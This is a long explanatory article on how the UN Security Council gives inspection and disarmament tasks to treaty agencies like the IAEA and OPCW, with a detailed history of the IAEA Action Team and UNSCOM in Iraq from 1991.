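# Security Council mandates carried out by treaty agencies, from the IAEA Iraq Action Team onward

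## How the Security Council can give work to an agency founded by treaty

The United Nations Security Council has several times asked an international organisation that it did not create to inspect or disarm a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons, did such work in Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons, did so in Syria. Both are treaty agencies, meaning that each has its own founding treaty or statute, member states, governing bodies and budget. A Council task is work that the Security Council asks or directs such an agency to do in addition to the work under its own treaty.

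Agency staff carrying out a Council task answer to the agency's members, but the task comes from a much smaller group of states, five of which hold a veto.

### The Council and the two agencies

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour and the concurrence of all five permanent members, so any one of the five can veto it.

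The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Once it determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, it may decide on measures short of force, such as an embargo (Article 41), or on military action (Article 42). Article 29 separately lets the Council set up its own bodies, and it created two in succession, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. The Council writes the mandate of such a body and can dissolve it, but it has no comparable control over a treaty agency.

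Seventy states signed the IAEA's Statute in October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957), but the agency could come into existence only after eighteen had ratified it. All members meet in a General Conference, but the Board of Governors runs the agency. Under the Statute, the General Conference elects 22 of the Board's members, and the outgoing Board designates the others from the states most advanced in atomic technology. Each governor has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions require a simple majority, but the budget requires a two-thirds majority. The Director General heads the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, and works "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board of Governors". Members share the costs on a scale that follows UN principles.

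The OPCW has a similar structure. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes every party to the treaty a member, and a party cannot lose its membership. The highest body is the Conference of the States Parties. An Executive Council of 41 elected states works under it, supervising the secretariat and deciding matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. ("The Council" on its own always means the Security Council.) States parties pay the costs, again on an adjusted UN scale.

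The IAEA's founding treaty also forbids the Director General and staff to "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses nearly the same words for the OPCW. On a literal reading, the Security Council is an external source, so inspectors need a basis in their agency's own rules before they can act on a Council task.

### Whom the legal texts bind

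Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 103 puts their Charter obligations above those under any other international agreement, so a government cannot use another treaty to justify disobeying a binding Council decision. But the IAEA and the OPCW are not UN members, and neither article mentions duties for international organisations.

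Article 48(2) of the UN Charter comes closest to closing that gap. It requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions directly and "through their action in the appropriate international agencies of which they are members". In practice, once the Council made a decision, the governments on the IAEA's Board would be bound, as UN members, to vote to carry it out, and the Board would then direct the Director General. The duty rests on each government individually, and Article 48(2) contains no order to the Board itself. If a majority of governors voted the other way, their governments would arguably be in breach of the Charter.

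Where the IAEA's Statute deals with the Security Council, it mostly covers what the agency must report to the Council. Article III.B.4 requires the agency to notify the Council when its activities raise questions within the Council's competence. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report a state's breach of its undertakings to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to every member of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Neither provision addresses the Council giving work to the agency.

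A treaty agency's relationship agreement sets out how it and the UN cooperate. The IAEA's entered into force on 14 November 1957, and the IAEA reproduced it in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959). Article V obliges the agency to "consider" any resolution relating to it that the General Assembly or one of the UN's councils adopts, and to report on request what it did as a result. Article IX, which covers only the Security Council, is stronger. The agency "shall co-operate with the Security Council" and must supply, when the Council requests it, the "information and assistance" that the Council needs to keep or restore peace. This duty binds the IAEA as an organisation, and a request is enough to trigger it. A Council resolution that "requests" the Director General to do something therefore has legal force under Article IX, even though the verb is mild.

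Article XVI of the IAEA Statute authorises the Board, with the General Conference's approval, to conclude an agreement with the UN. The agreement must provide for the submission of reports and the consideration of resolutions. The negotiators added a duty to assist the Security Council, which the Statute does not require.

The drafting papers partly show how they came to add it. In a document that the United Nations (1956) circulated to its advisory committee on atomic energy, the United States proposed that the agency should have "due regard" to its members' obligations under Article 48(2), and should also cooperate with the Council by furnishing information and assistance. The final Article IX kept the duty to cooperate but left out the reference to Article 48(2). The Charter still binds UN members, but the omission means that the agency's duty does not depend on what its members owe the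 UN.

The clause seems to have caused little argument. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting (Closed)* (1957), the committee, chaired by Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, approved Article IX on 29 May 1957 after one change of wording from Brazil, and nobody asked what "assistance" might include. At the same meeting, Brazil also had Article II, on confidential information, made subject to Article IX. As a result, the IAEA may normally withhold from the UN what a member has told it in confidence, but not when the Council makes a request under Article IX.

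The delegates spent far longer on the agency's status. India's representative recalled that the General Assembly had deliberately avoided calling the IAEA a "specialized agency", the Charter's term for bodies such as the International Labour Organisation that work with the UN on economic and social matters. The Soviet representative said the IAEA was much closer to the UN than those bodies were. The resulting agreement recognises the IAEA as working "under the aegis of the United Nations" and, one paragraph later, as "an autonomous international organization". Anyone arguing about a Council task has since been able to cite either description.

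The OPCW's texts are more qualified than the IAEA's. Article VIII, paragraph 36, of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the Executive Council, "in cases of particular gravity and urgency", to bring a matter directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. This too is a duty to report. The duty to help comes from the relationship agreement that the OPCW and the UN signed in October 2000 and that, by the OPCW's account, entered into force in 2001. The General Assembly annexed the agreement's text to *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001). Article II.3 of the agreement follows the IAEA's cooperation clause almost word for word on "information and assistance". The OPCW must provide these to the General Assembly as well as the Security Council, but only "within its competence and in accordance with the provisions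 of the Convention".

Because of that limiting phrase, if the Council asked the OPCW for something the Convention does not allow, the OPCW could reply that the cooperation clause does not cover it. The IAEA's Article IX has no such phrase. The rules on confidential information also differ. The OPCW's confidentiality article gives way to the cooperation clause, as the IAEA's does, but the OPCW's cooperation clause stays within the Convention, and the Convention requires the OPCW to take every precaution to protect confidential information, so the override is partly circular. The head of the IAEA may brief the Security Council at the Council's invitation, whereas the head of the OPCW may do so "as duly mandated by the Executive Council".

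The OPCW's agreement provides in advance for one outside task. If someone alleges that chemical weapons were used by a state outside the Convention, or in territory that no party controls, the OPCW must cooperate with the UN Secretary-General and place its resources at his disposal if he asks. His request does not need a Security Council vote.

Agencies outside weapons inspection also have clauses of this kind. The UN's agreement with the International Seabed Authority (2022), which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, has an article headed "Assistance to the Security Council". Drafters of a treaty for a new agency could copy such a clause, though the difference between the IAEA's wording and the OPCW's shows how much a dozen extra words can change its meaning.

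### Reporting a state, ordering a state, tasking an agency

The Security Council and the IAEA are related in three ways, which rest on different texts and place obligations on different parties. Accounts of Iraq or Iran often treat the three as one.

An agency may report a state to the Council, as the IAEA's Board did with Iran in February 2006 after an investigation of more than three years. The governing body initiates the report and has some discretion in doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) notes that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but delayed the referral to give Tehran more time. A report neither creates new work for inspectors nor obliges the Council to act.

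The Council may order a state to cooperate with an agency, as it did in resolutions between 2006 and 2010 that required Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation. Such an order binds the state under Article 25, and the agency continues its existing work with the Council's backing. The IAEA Board had called on Iran in September 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment, and Iran did so for a time under a voluntary deal with three European governments. The Council later made suspension a legal obligation.

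The Council may instead give the agency a new task. In April 1991, resolution 687 asked the IAEA's Director General to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities and to plan and carry out the destruction or removal of its weapons-related items. Such a task gives the agency work, and usually powers, that it did not have under its agreement with the state. For the IAEA, this is the safeguards agreement, which lets it verify that the state does not divert nuclear material to weapons.

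All three can occur in one case, in no fixed order. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) gives the chronology of one such case. The Council gave the IAEA its new task on 3 April 1991. Inspectors working on that task then found an undeclared enrichment programme, and on 18 July the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, a finding it reported to the Council. On 15 August the Council made fresh demands on Iraq in resolution 707. The Council can therefore give an agency a task without waiting for a referral from the agency's governing body, and the task may itself lead to a referral.

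A task can also begin inside the agency. A factsheet by the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, describes how the OPCW's Executive Council decided on the removal of declared chemical weapons from Syria in 2013 and from Libya in 2016, and the Security Council endorsed each decision by resolution. This order gives the agency's members a say over the terms before the Security Council adds its authority. By contrast, the IAEA's Board met to consider the agency's new obligations under resolution 687 on 6 May 1991, a month after the Security Council had voted.

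### Six questions about independence

The IAEA's agreement describes the agency as "autonomous", and the OPCW's uses "independent, autonomous". These words explain little about how independent an agency is once its inspectors are in the field for the Council. An agency can keep full control of its laboratory results and still depend on a few governments for aircraft and tips about where to look. It is more useful to break independence into six questions, since an agency may be independent in some respects and dependent in others during the same task.

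1. Who may accept or refuse the task? The relationship agreements bind each agency as a whole and do not name the organ that replies to a Council request. Resolution 687 addressed the Director General, who works under the Board. Whether the Board could have declined is a matter of dispute.

2. Who directs the field work? In ordinary inspections the Director General does, under the governing body. A resolution can hand part of the direction to somebody else: in Iraq, resolution 687 left the designation of additional sites to the Special Commission, UNSCOM.

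3. Who draws the findings? What inspectors saw is one matter, and whether the state has met its obligations is another. Resolution 707 split the second of these, since the Council was to determine whether Iraq complied with the Council's resolutions and the IAEA whether it complied with its safeguards agreement.

4. Who supplies money, staff and intelligence? The IAEA's agreement provides only for consultations on the "most equitable manner" of financing special services, and the OPCW's leaves expenses to "separate arrangements". Voluntary contributions can fill the gap, and the International Peace Institute notes that the OPCW has sought and received them for particular investigations. On intelligence, the IAEA Statute leaves each member to judge what information would be helpful to share, so an agency may get much from one government and nothing from the next.

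5. Who can end the task? Where a resolution sets no end date, closing the task takes another Council decision, and the veto then works in reverse: one permanent member can keep a mandate alive that the other fourteen members of the Council would like to close.

6. What happens to the agency's ordinary treaty work? It may carry on alongside the task. Resolution 687 told the IAEA to take account of Iraq's rights and obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, when it planned the long-term monitoring. It may also suffer. The Council's sanctions of August 1990 had already led the IAEA to suspend its technical cooperation with Iraq, and an inspector whom the agency sends out on a Council task is not inspecting anywhere else.

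## Iraq, 1991: the nuclear mandate and its division between the IAEA and UNSCOM

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out by the end of February 1991. On 3 April the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687. Iraq could keep its conventional forces, but it had to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile work, and asked the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, to carry out the nuclear work with UNSCOM's help.

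Few people expected the job to last long. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the embargo on Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the weapons terms, and diplomats assumed that Iraq would readily give up its remaining weapons to regain the income. Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who became UNSCOM's first Executive Chairman, told an interviewer that he had planned on six months (Ekéus 1998).

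### Why the Council split the work

In 1991 no treaty agency dealt with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW did not yet exist. The Council therefore needed a new body for this work, and it had almost no precedent to follow. Ekéus (2023), in *Iraq Disarmed*, names one, the commission that the victors of the First World War sent to disarm Germany.

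The IAEA already had trained nuclear inspectors, laboratories and a safeguards agreement with Iraq, but it had a poor record there. Its inspectors had visited Iraq regularly before the war without detecting anything prohibited, and according to Ekéus the agency had called Iraq's conduct "exemplary". In the consultations before the vote, the United States pressed for UNSCOM to take on the nuclear work too.

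American officials disagreed about whether to involve the IAEA. Blix (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix*, describes "a big fight in Washington". Robert Gallucci, a State Department official who helped draft the resolution and then became Ekéus's deputy, wanted to leave the agency out, as did several colleagues. Ambassador Kennedy, the US governor on the IAEA's Board, objected that this would undermine confidence in the agency generally. Blix thinks Kennedy's argument won, while Ekéus credits France and Britain, which insisted on a role for the IAEA. Both may be right, since Washington had to settle its own position and then negotiate a text with the other permanent members. Gallucci (1998) remembers that the drafters fought over the IAEA's role and its relationship with the Council.

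The critics were right about the agency's record, although in April 1991 they could not yet prove how much it had missed. Some evidence existed. Blix (2000) recounts that Iraq had held American hostages at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and that US laboratories later found particles on their clothes that pointed to uranium enrichment, the process that can turn natural uranium into bomb material. In 2016 he doubted that any intelligence agency had concrete knowledge at the time, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier account. The scale of the programme came to light only in June and July 1991, during inspections that the IAEA itself led.

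Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, explains why inspectors missed so much. They went to Tuwaitha twice a year and saw the facilities that Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. Dillon and Baute, in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, concede that safeguards failed but blame the system, which did not cover undeclared material, rather than the staff who applied it. The two men led the IAEA's Iraq work in turn and so had a stake in that verdict, but the limits on inspectors' access support it. Resolution 687 nevertheless gave the agency the task of finding what Iraq had not declared, although it had almost no practice at that.

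The compromise that followed from this weakness gave the IAEA the nuclear mandate and UNSCOM the power to decide which undeclared sites to search. According to Blix, the officials who had wanted to bypass the IAEA also secured the budget for UNSCOM's headquarters in New York.

The IAEA already had an inspectorate and started sooner than UNSCOM. Gallucci recalls that UNSCOM began with four people: Ekéus, himself, one staff member and a secretary. The first IAEA team left for Baghdad on 14 May. UNSCOM started its first chemical inspection on 9 June and its first missile inspection on 30 June, according to the UN's chronology. Thorne attributes the difference to the IAEA inspectors having worked together before. Although he belonged to the IAEA team, the dates support his account.

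Accounts conflict on whether the IAEA had any say in its own mandate. Blix said in 2000 that nobody had consulted the agency. But in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, a US government laboratory, the IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos says that Blix sent him and Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's legal director, to New York to protect the IAEA's rights while the Americans were drafting. They met Gallucci and came away with a guarantee that the IAEA would do the nuclear part without too much interference, and a promise that the UN would cover logistics. Perricos's account is more detailed, and UNSCOM did later provide the logistics. Perhaps Blix meant only that nobody had consulted the agency formally.

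### Four tasks and their deadlines

Paragraph 12 of resolution 687 sets out Iraq's nuclear obligations. Iraq had to agree never to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, weapon-usable material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), or any related components, research or factories. It had 15 days to declare everything it already had in these categories. It also had to place its weapon-usable material under the IAEA's "exclusive control" and accept inspections, the destruction of prohibited items, and long-term monitoring.

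In paragraph 13 the Council asked the Director General to do four things.

1. Inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities immediately, at the places that Iraq declared and at any others that UNSCOM designated. Iraq used all of its 15 days and then declared, on 18 April, that it had nothing. The IAEA queried this the next day, and on 27 April Iraq sent a list of materials and facilities. Dillon and Baute judge the list reasonably accurate for the assets that the agency already knew about, but it left out every site that Iraq had built specifically for the weapons programme.

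2. Submit a plan within 45 days for the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of everything that paragraph 12 covered. Blix sent it on 15 May, three days early.

3. Carry out that plan within 45 days of the Council's approval. The Council approved it on 17 June, which put the deadline at 1 August. In the event, destruction continued until November 1992, and the last irradiated reactor fuel left for Russia in February 1994.

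4. Submit a plan within 120 days for ongoing monitoring and verification, the long-term inspections meant to keep Iraq from starting again. It had to include an inventory of all Iraqi nuclear material subject to IAEA verification. Blix submitted it on 29 July, again three days early.

The deadlines for writing plans were realistic, but the deadline for destruction was realistic only if Iraq's programme was small and its declaration honest. The Council put the agency in charge of drafting the plans, which let the agency propose the powers it would need. The Council then approved those powers under Chapter VII, which made them binding on Iraq.

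The Council addressed its request to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, not to the agency as a whole. Ekéus says the Council did this deliberately, because it wanted the agency's technical skills but did not want the Board of Governors or the General Conference to start negotiating over how inspectors should work. In his book he adds that both bodies disliked intrusive inspections. Ekéus headed UNSCOM, the IAEA's rival, and is not a neutral witness on the Board's attitudes, though the wording of the resolution fits his explanation. The resolution could not exclude the Board entirely, since Blix still worked under its control.

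The request reached Blix "through the Secretary-General", and he sent his plans and reports to the Council the same way. Ekéus, UNSCOM's Executive Chairman, reported directly to the Council, briefed its new President at the start of each month, and telephoned the permanent members in the early hours when Iraq blocked a team. Blix later obtained the Council's agreement to report to it once a year on the agency's work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because UNSCOM had frequent access to the Council and the IAEA did not.

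### The Action Team and the Board

Blix set up the Action Team on 15 April 1991, twelve days after the vote. Maurizio Zifferero, an Italian who was the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Research and Isotopes, led it. He had worked with Iraq on its civilian nuclear programme for more than a decade, which Blix saw as an advantage. Journalists later accused Zifferero of bias, a charge that Ekéus rejects. By Thorne's count, Zifferero had three senior professionals and two clerical staff, and they had to draw on resources that the agency had not budgeted for.

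The team was outside the Department of Safeguards, which carried out the IAEA's ordinary inspections. Blix says he wanted a separate group because inspectors working under resolution 687 would have far wider rights than safeguards inspectors. The separation was never complete. Perricos, who ran operations as Zifferero's deputy, refused to move his office from the safeguards floor to the Action Team's. He wanted the department's inspectors to see him as one of them, since he would be asking them to go to Iraq. Blix agreed that the department would give priority to releasing anyone the team asked for.

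The first inspection team had 35 members. Some were experienced safeguards staff, and governments lent specialists in enrichment and weapons technology, subjects on which the agency had less expertise. New York supplied some armed guards. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* describes the leadership of the inspections by experts from outside the safeguards system as a special strength. But at least two of the leaders, Perricos on the first inspection and Thorne on the fifth, came from the Department of Safeguards.

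The Board of Governors met on 6 May 1991 at Blix's request. He argued that the IAEA had to cooperate because the Council had acted under Chapter VII and the relationship agreement obliged the agency to help when the Council asked.

The Board did not test the argument. It "noted with appreciation" what Blix had done and was doing, and asked him to keep it informed as appropriate. He had started the work on his own authority and told the Board afterwards. By the time the Board responded, the Action Team was three weeks old and had exchanged letters with Baghdad, and its first inspectors were due to leave in eight days. The IAEA's chronology records no vote on whether to take the task. The governors may have believed that they had no choice, or they may have consented by staying silent.

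Lawyers could question the Chapter VII half of his case. *UN Disarmament and Arms Control in the Case of Iraq* (1992), an article in a German journal of international law, finds a basis for resolution 687 in Chapter VII but notes that, on a restrictive reading, the Council can impose only the kinds of sanctions and military action that Articles 41 and 42 describe, and neither article mentions disarming a state. The words "may include" before the list of measures in Article 41 count against that reading. Iraq had also formally accepted the resolution on 6 April, which in Ekéus's view gave it something of the force of a contract.

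### Who did what in the nuclear field

Resolution 687 and the practice that grew up around it divided the nuclear work as follows.

| Work | IAEA | UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Site designation | Inspects sites that Iraq declares; can ask UNSCOM to name others | Alone decides which undeclared sites inspectors may enter |
| Logistics and aircraft | Supplies most inspectors and the nuclear laboratories | Supplies aircraft, communications, equipment and the Baghdad office |
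| Money | Begins with unbudgeted resources | Controls the operational budget |
| Intelligence | Receives selected material; later has its own briefings in Vienna | Is the main recipient of what governments share |
| Custody and removal of nuclear material | Has exclusive control | Assists |
| Destruction | Writes the plan and supervises the Iraqis who carry it out | Assists |
| Monitoring | Carries out the nuclear plan | Carries out a separate plan for other weapons; supports and coordinates with the IAEA |
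| Export and import control | Develops the system jointly with UNSCOM and the Council's sanctions committee | Shares the same task |

Ekéus also writes in his book that UNSCOM had the authority to decide on destruction at undeclared nuclear sites. Paragraph 13 makes no exception for such sites, and requests a plan from the Director General that covers all the prohibited nuclear items, declared or not.

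The most important power the IAEA lacked was the power to designate sites for inspection. Under ordinary safeguards in 1991, inspectors checked only the nuclear sites that a state declared. In Iraq, the Council also let them enter undeclared sites. But only UNSCOM's Executive Chairman could designate those sites, even when the suspected activity was nuclear and an IAEA team would do the inspecting. According to Blix, UNSCOM analysed the intelligence and told the IAEA which sites to inspect.

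An IAEA analyst in Vienna who wanted to inspect a suspicious building needed permission from UNSCOM in New York. Ekéus says he granted such requests as a matter of course, but he allowed for exceptions because an early visit could give away another UNSCOM investigation. UNSCOM could therefore hold back a nuclear inspection for reasons unrelated to Iraq's nuclear program.

The power to designate sites also affected whom the inspectors turned to for orders. When Iraq first blocked an IAEA team, in June 1991, its leader, David Kay, asked Ekéus for instructions, although he worked for Blix. Ekéus had designated the site, and he took the matter to the Council. In September, Iraqi officials trapped another IAEA-led team in a Baghdad car park in a dispute over documents. The Council's President then told the press that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites or materials were subject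 to inspection.

Ekéus and Blix explain the arrangement differently. According to Ekéus, the Council wanted to shield the IAEA from the confrontational part of the work, the search for what Iraq was hiding. Blix thinks the CIA and others in Washington wanted the choice of sites to stay close to their own intelligence. The arrangement gave the IAEA little protection, since its inspectors still had to stand at the gates of the sites UNSCOM had chosen. Blix's explanation also accounts for why the money was placed in New York, but he presents it as his own inference, and he was in Vienna when the drafters made the choice.

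At first, the Action Team received intelligence second-hand, in what Thorne calls "sanitized versions". Governments later began to brief the IAEA directly, because its chief inspectors needed to know why a site had been designated before they led a team there. UNSCOM still kept the right to designate sites.

UNSCOM had few logistical resources at the start. Gallucci recalls chartering a Romanian aircraft and hiring bomb-disposal specialists from private firms, which would not go without insurance. He had expected the US government to help, but its officials, especially in the Defense Department, replied that they had done their share. UNSCOM later ran the aircraft and the Baghdad office, and the IAEA came to depend on both. According to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, this dependence was part of the reason the agency's inspectors left Iraq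 in December 1998, when UNSCOM decided to withdraw.

The two organisations also read their mandates differently. According to Blix in 2000, UNSCOM felt it had a certain overall responsibility for every inspection in Iraq, while the IAEA held that its nuclear mandate was separate and independent. The IAEA could point out that the Council had asked its Director General to act, with UNSCOM assisting him. UNSCOM could reply that the text let it decide where the IAEA could go, a power an assistant would not normally have. Dillon and Baute later listed among their lessons that responsibilities should be "precisely defined and devoid of ambiguity". Blix thought the friction never made the inspections less effective.

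### Two findings of breach

By the summer of 1991 Iraq had two sets of nuclear obligations. The IAEA's Board judged Iraq's compliance with the safeguards agreement, and the Security Council judged its compliance with resolution 687.

After Blix formally told the Board that some of Iraq's conduct broke the agreement, the Board found Iraq in breach in a resolution of 18 July. In the same resolution, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995), it asked Blix to keep the Board and the General Conference informed of progress under resolution 687. This gave the governors information about the Council task but no control over it. On 9 August Blix sent them a further report, that Iraq had produced and separated plutonium in safeguarded facilities without declaring it. Thorne puts the amount at six grams, far too little for a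 weapon.

On 15 August, in resolution 707, the Council found that Iraq had committed a "material breach" of resolution 687 and demanded full, final and complete disclosure of Iraq's weapons programmes. On Ekéus's reading, a material breach ended the ceasefire and made new military action lawful. If he is right, what a civilian agency's inspectors observed could become part of a legal case for war.

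In resolution 707 the Council also ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. The order went well beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets its members run reactors and enrich uranium under safeguards. The ban would last until the Council found Iraq in full compliance with resolution 707 and paragraphs 12 and 13 of resolution 687, and the IAEA found it in full compliance with its safeguards agreement.

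The agency therefore had to make its own determination, which the Council could not make for it. The resolution names "the IAEA" and not the Director General, so the decision presumably belonged to the Board, which had found the breach in July. A favourable determination by the agency was not enough to lift the ban, because the Council also had to make its own, which any permanent member could veto. Lifting the oil embargo required only the Council's agreement.

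Blix gave the Board his opinion on whether Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, but he gave the Council no opinion on compliance because, as Dillon and Baute explain, it had asked him only to report on his progress with the tasks. In his reports under resolution 687, he kept to facts and findings and deliberately avoided "value judgements".

The agency soon stopped making separate safeguards visits, reasoning that inspections under resolution 687 went so much further than safeguards inspections that such visits would add nothing. It resumed them in December 1999, a year after the Council's inspections had stopped.

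### From a 45-day task to open-ended monitoring

The work took longer than planned, so the Council had to keep passing resolutions. In resolution 699, of 17 June 1991, it approved the IAEA's destruction plan and confirmed that the IAEA and UNSCOM had continuing authority to carry out the weapons section of resolution 687. Without that confirmation, Iraq might have argued that the agency's right to destroy equipment expired after the 45 days.

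On 11 October, in resolution 715, the UN Security Council approved separate monitoring plans for the IAEA and UNSCOM. The Council "decides" that UNSCOM, its own subsidiary organ, shall carry out its plan but "requests" the IAEA's Director General to carry out his, a difference that reflects each body's legal position. The IAEA's plan gave inspectors rights of access that Dillon and Baute call far beyond anything a state would voluntarily concede.

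Resolution 715 also settled some of the long-term division of labour. UNSCOM kept its power to choose further locations for inspections and overflights. It was to continue supplying the Director General with expertise, logistics and information, but now "by mutual agreement", which on paper allowed him to decline its help. The Council asked for reports at least every six months. It encouraged governments to contribute cash and equipment while maintaining that Iraq was liable for the full cost, so both organisations took on a task of indefinite length without guaranteed income.

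Iraq called the monitoring plans unlawful and refused to accept resolution 715 until 26 November 1993. Without waiting for Iraq's consent, the IAEA began regular radiation surveys of the country's main waterways in 1992 to look for traces of prohibited work.

Inspectors inside Iraq could still examine foreign equipment only after it had arrived, and only if they knew where to look. Imports had been central to the secret programme. Inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and that a well-funded network had bought equipment abroad. The Council had therefore asked the IAEA, UNSCOM and its own sanctions committee, in resolution 715, to design a system for monitoring future sales to Iraq of items that could serve a weapons programme. They took more than four years to do so, and the Council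 approved the system on 27 March 1996 in resolution 1051, which obliged Iraq to cooperate with UNSCOM and the IAEA's Director General in running it.

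## Iraq, 1991–2007: how the IAEA's independence held up in the field

The IAEA's Action Team had access to Iraq from May 1991 to December 1998. In that time it did most of what resolution 687 required, using aircraft, money and intelligence supplied by others. The agency had little control over where its inspectors went or whose information they acted on, but much more over what it concluded from their findings.

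### The Action Team's record

Dillon and Baute count thirty inspection campaigns between 15 May 1991 and 24 July 1997. The Action Team assembled a new group for each one, mainly from the agency's own safeguards inspectors and from laboratories in member states. The inspectors destroyed more than 2,500 items of equipment, and destroyed or made unusable over 500 tonnes of special aluminium alloy and about 80 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong steel. Iraq had bought these metals for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Under IAEA supervision, the Iraqis demolished the main technical buildings that the war had left standing, above all at Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to develop and build its weapons.

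The highly enriched fuel from Iraq's research reactors was harder to deal with because no government wanted it. David Kay, an American who led two of the most important inspections, describes the search for a country to take it in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). The United States and others feared the reaction at home to importing nuclear material, and a British and French consortium asked a price that Kay calls outrageous. The fuel went to Russia because Russia would do the work cheaply.

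While the Action Team destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, it also pieced together what the programme had consisted of. Iraq had spent more than three billion dollars, most of it on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms needed for a bomb from the heavier ones. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient. Dillon and Baute estimate that Iraq's two plants, one nearly complete and the other still under construction, would together have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon. Iraq had built only one working centrifuge of its better design. At the output Dillon and Baute report, a hundred such machines would have needed a year to produce one kilogram.

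Until August 1995 the team did not know how far Iraq had got in designing a weapon, or where it had done its centrifuge work. That month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the weapons programmes, fled the country. The Iraqi government invited the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad and claimed that Kamel had hidden information without its knowledge. The IAEA thought this unlikely but did not challenge the claim, because it wanted the new information to keep coming.

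Iraq now admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash programme to make one bomb from the reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. It also handed over documents that it said Kamel had hidden on his chicken farm. According to a 1995 IAEA report, the papers Iraq disclosed included a 198-page progress report from the weapon designers at Al Atheer, issued on 10 September 1991, when inspectors had already been in the country for four months.

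Kay believes that by mid-1992 the inspectors had learned almost everything they ever would, and he remembers the farm documents as mainly about biological weapons. He had left the IAEA by early 1992, and the agency's records do not support his account. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) describes a nearly complete set of the nuclear project's 1,572 technical reports, assembled from the farm and from later Iraqi handovers. The agency rejected Iraq's earlier declaration of about 70 pages and obtained a new one of more than 2,000 pages, including appendices.

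From August 1994 the Action Team also kept a Nuclear Monitoring Group in Iraq almost continuously. By August 1996 the group had carried out over 600 inspections, most without warning. About half took place in the last year of that period, including more than 30 at sites not inspected before, and the group found no sign of prohibited work that year. It also sampled the main rivers, collected airborne particles by car and helicopter, and relayed video from Iraqi factories to Vienna.

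The Action Team could sometimes make progress without secret intelligence. In May 1994, using open sources, it began looking for a machine that winds carbon fibre into centrifuge rotors. With help from the governments concerned, it traced the machine from Switzerland through Singapore to Jordan, where it turned up in November 1995. *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (IAEA, 2000) records that the agency destroyed it in May 2000.

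### The sixth inspection

The largest discoveries of 1991, however, began with intelligence from governments. As the first IAEA team was leaving Iraq in May, American photo interpreters noticed the Iraqis digging up large objects they had buried beside the Tuwaitha research centre before the team arrived. Kay went to Baghdad in June to find them. The US government would not let him show the photographs to the Iraqis, and he understood secondhand that President George H. W. Bush had made that decision himself.

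Blix had told inspectors to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of each visit, which gave the Iraqis time to move things. After about a week, Kay told his escorts he was going "toward" a base they already knew. On the way, his driver turned across the highway to the gate of a different base. His inspectors photographed a convoy of more than 85 vehicles carrying calutrons, the devices used in electromagnetic separation. Kay thinks he would have lost his job over the unannounced visit if he had found nothing.

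By September 1991, surprise was part of inspection planning. The IAEA supplied the legal authority and the chief inspector for the sixth nuclear inspection that month, but it did not design the mission. Gallucci, Ekéus's deputy at UNSCOM, says in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Robert Gallucci* (1998) that he did all the planning. Kay led the inspection because a nuclear mission had to have someone from the IAEA in charge, and Gallucci brought him to London to explain the plan. According to The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, the US government had given Gallucci sensitive information about the Iraqi programme, and the inspectors practised in another country beforehand. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* reported that nearly 30 of the team's 44 members were American.

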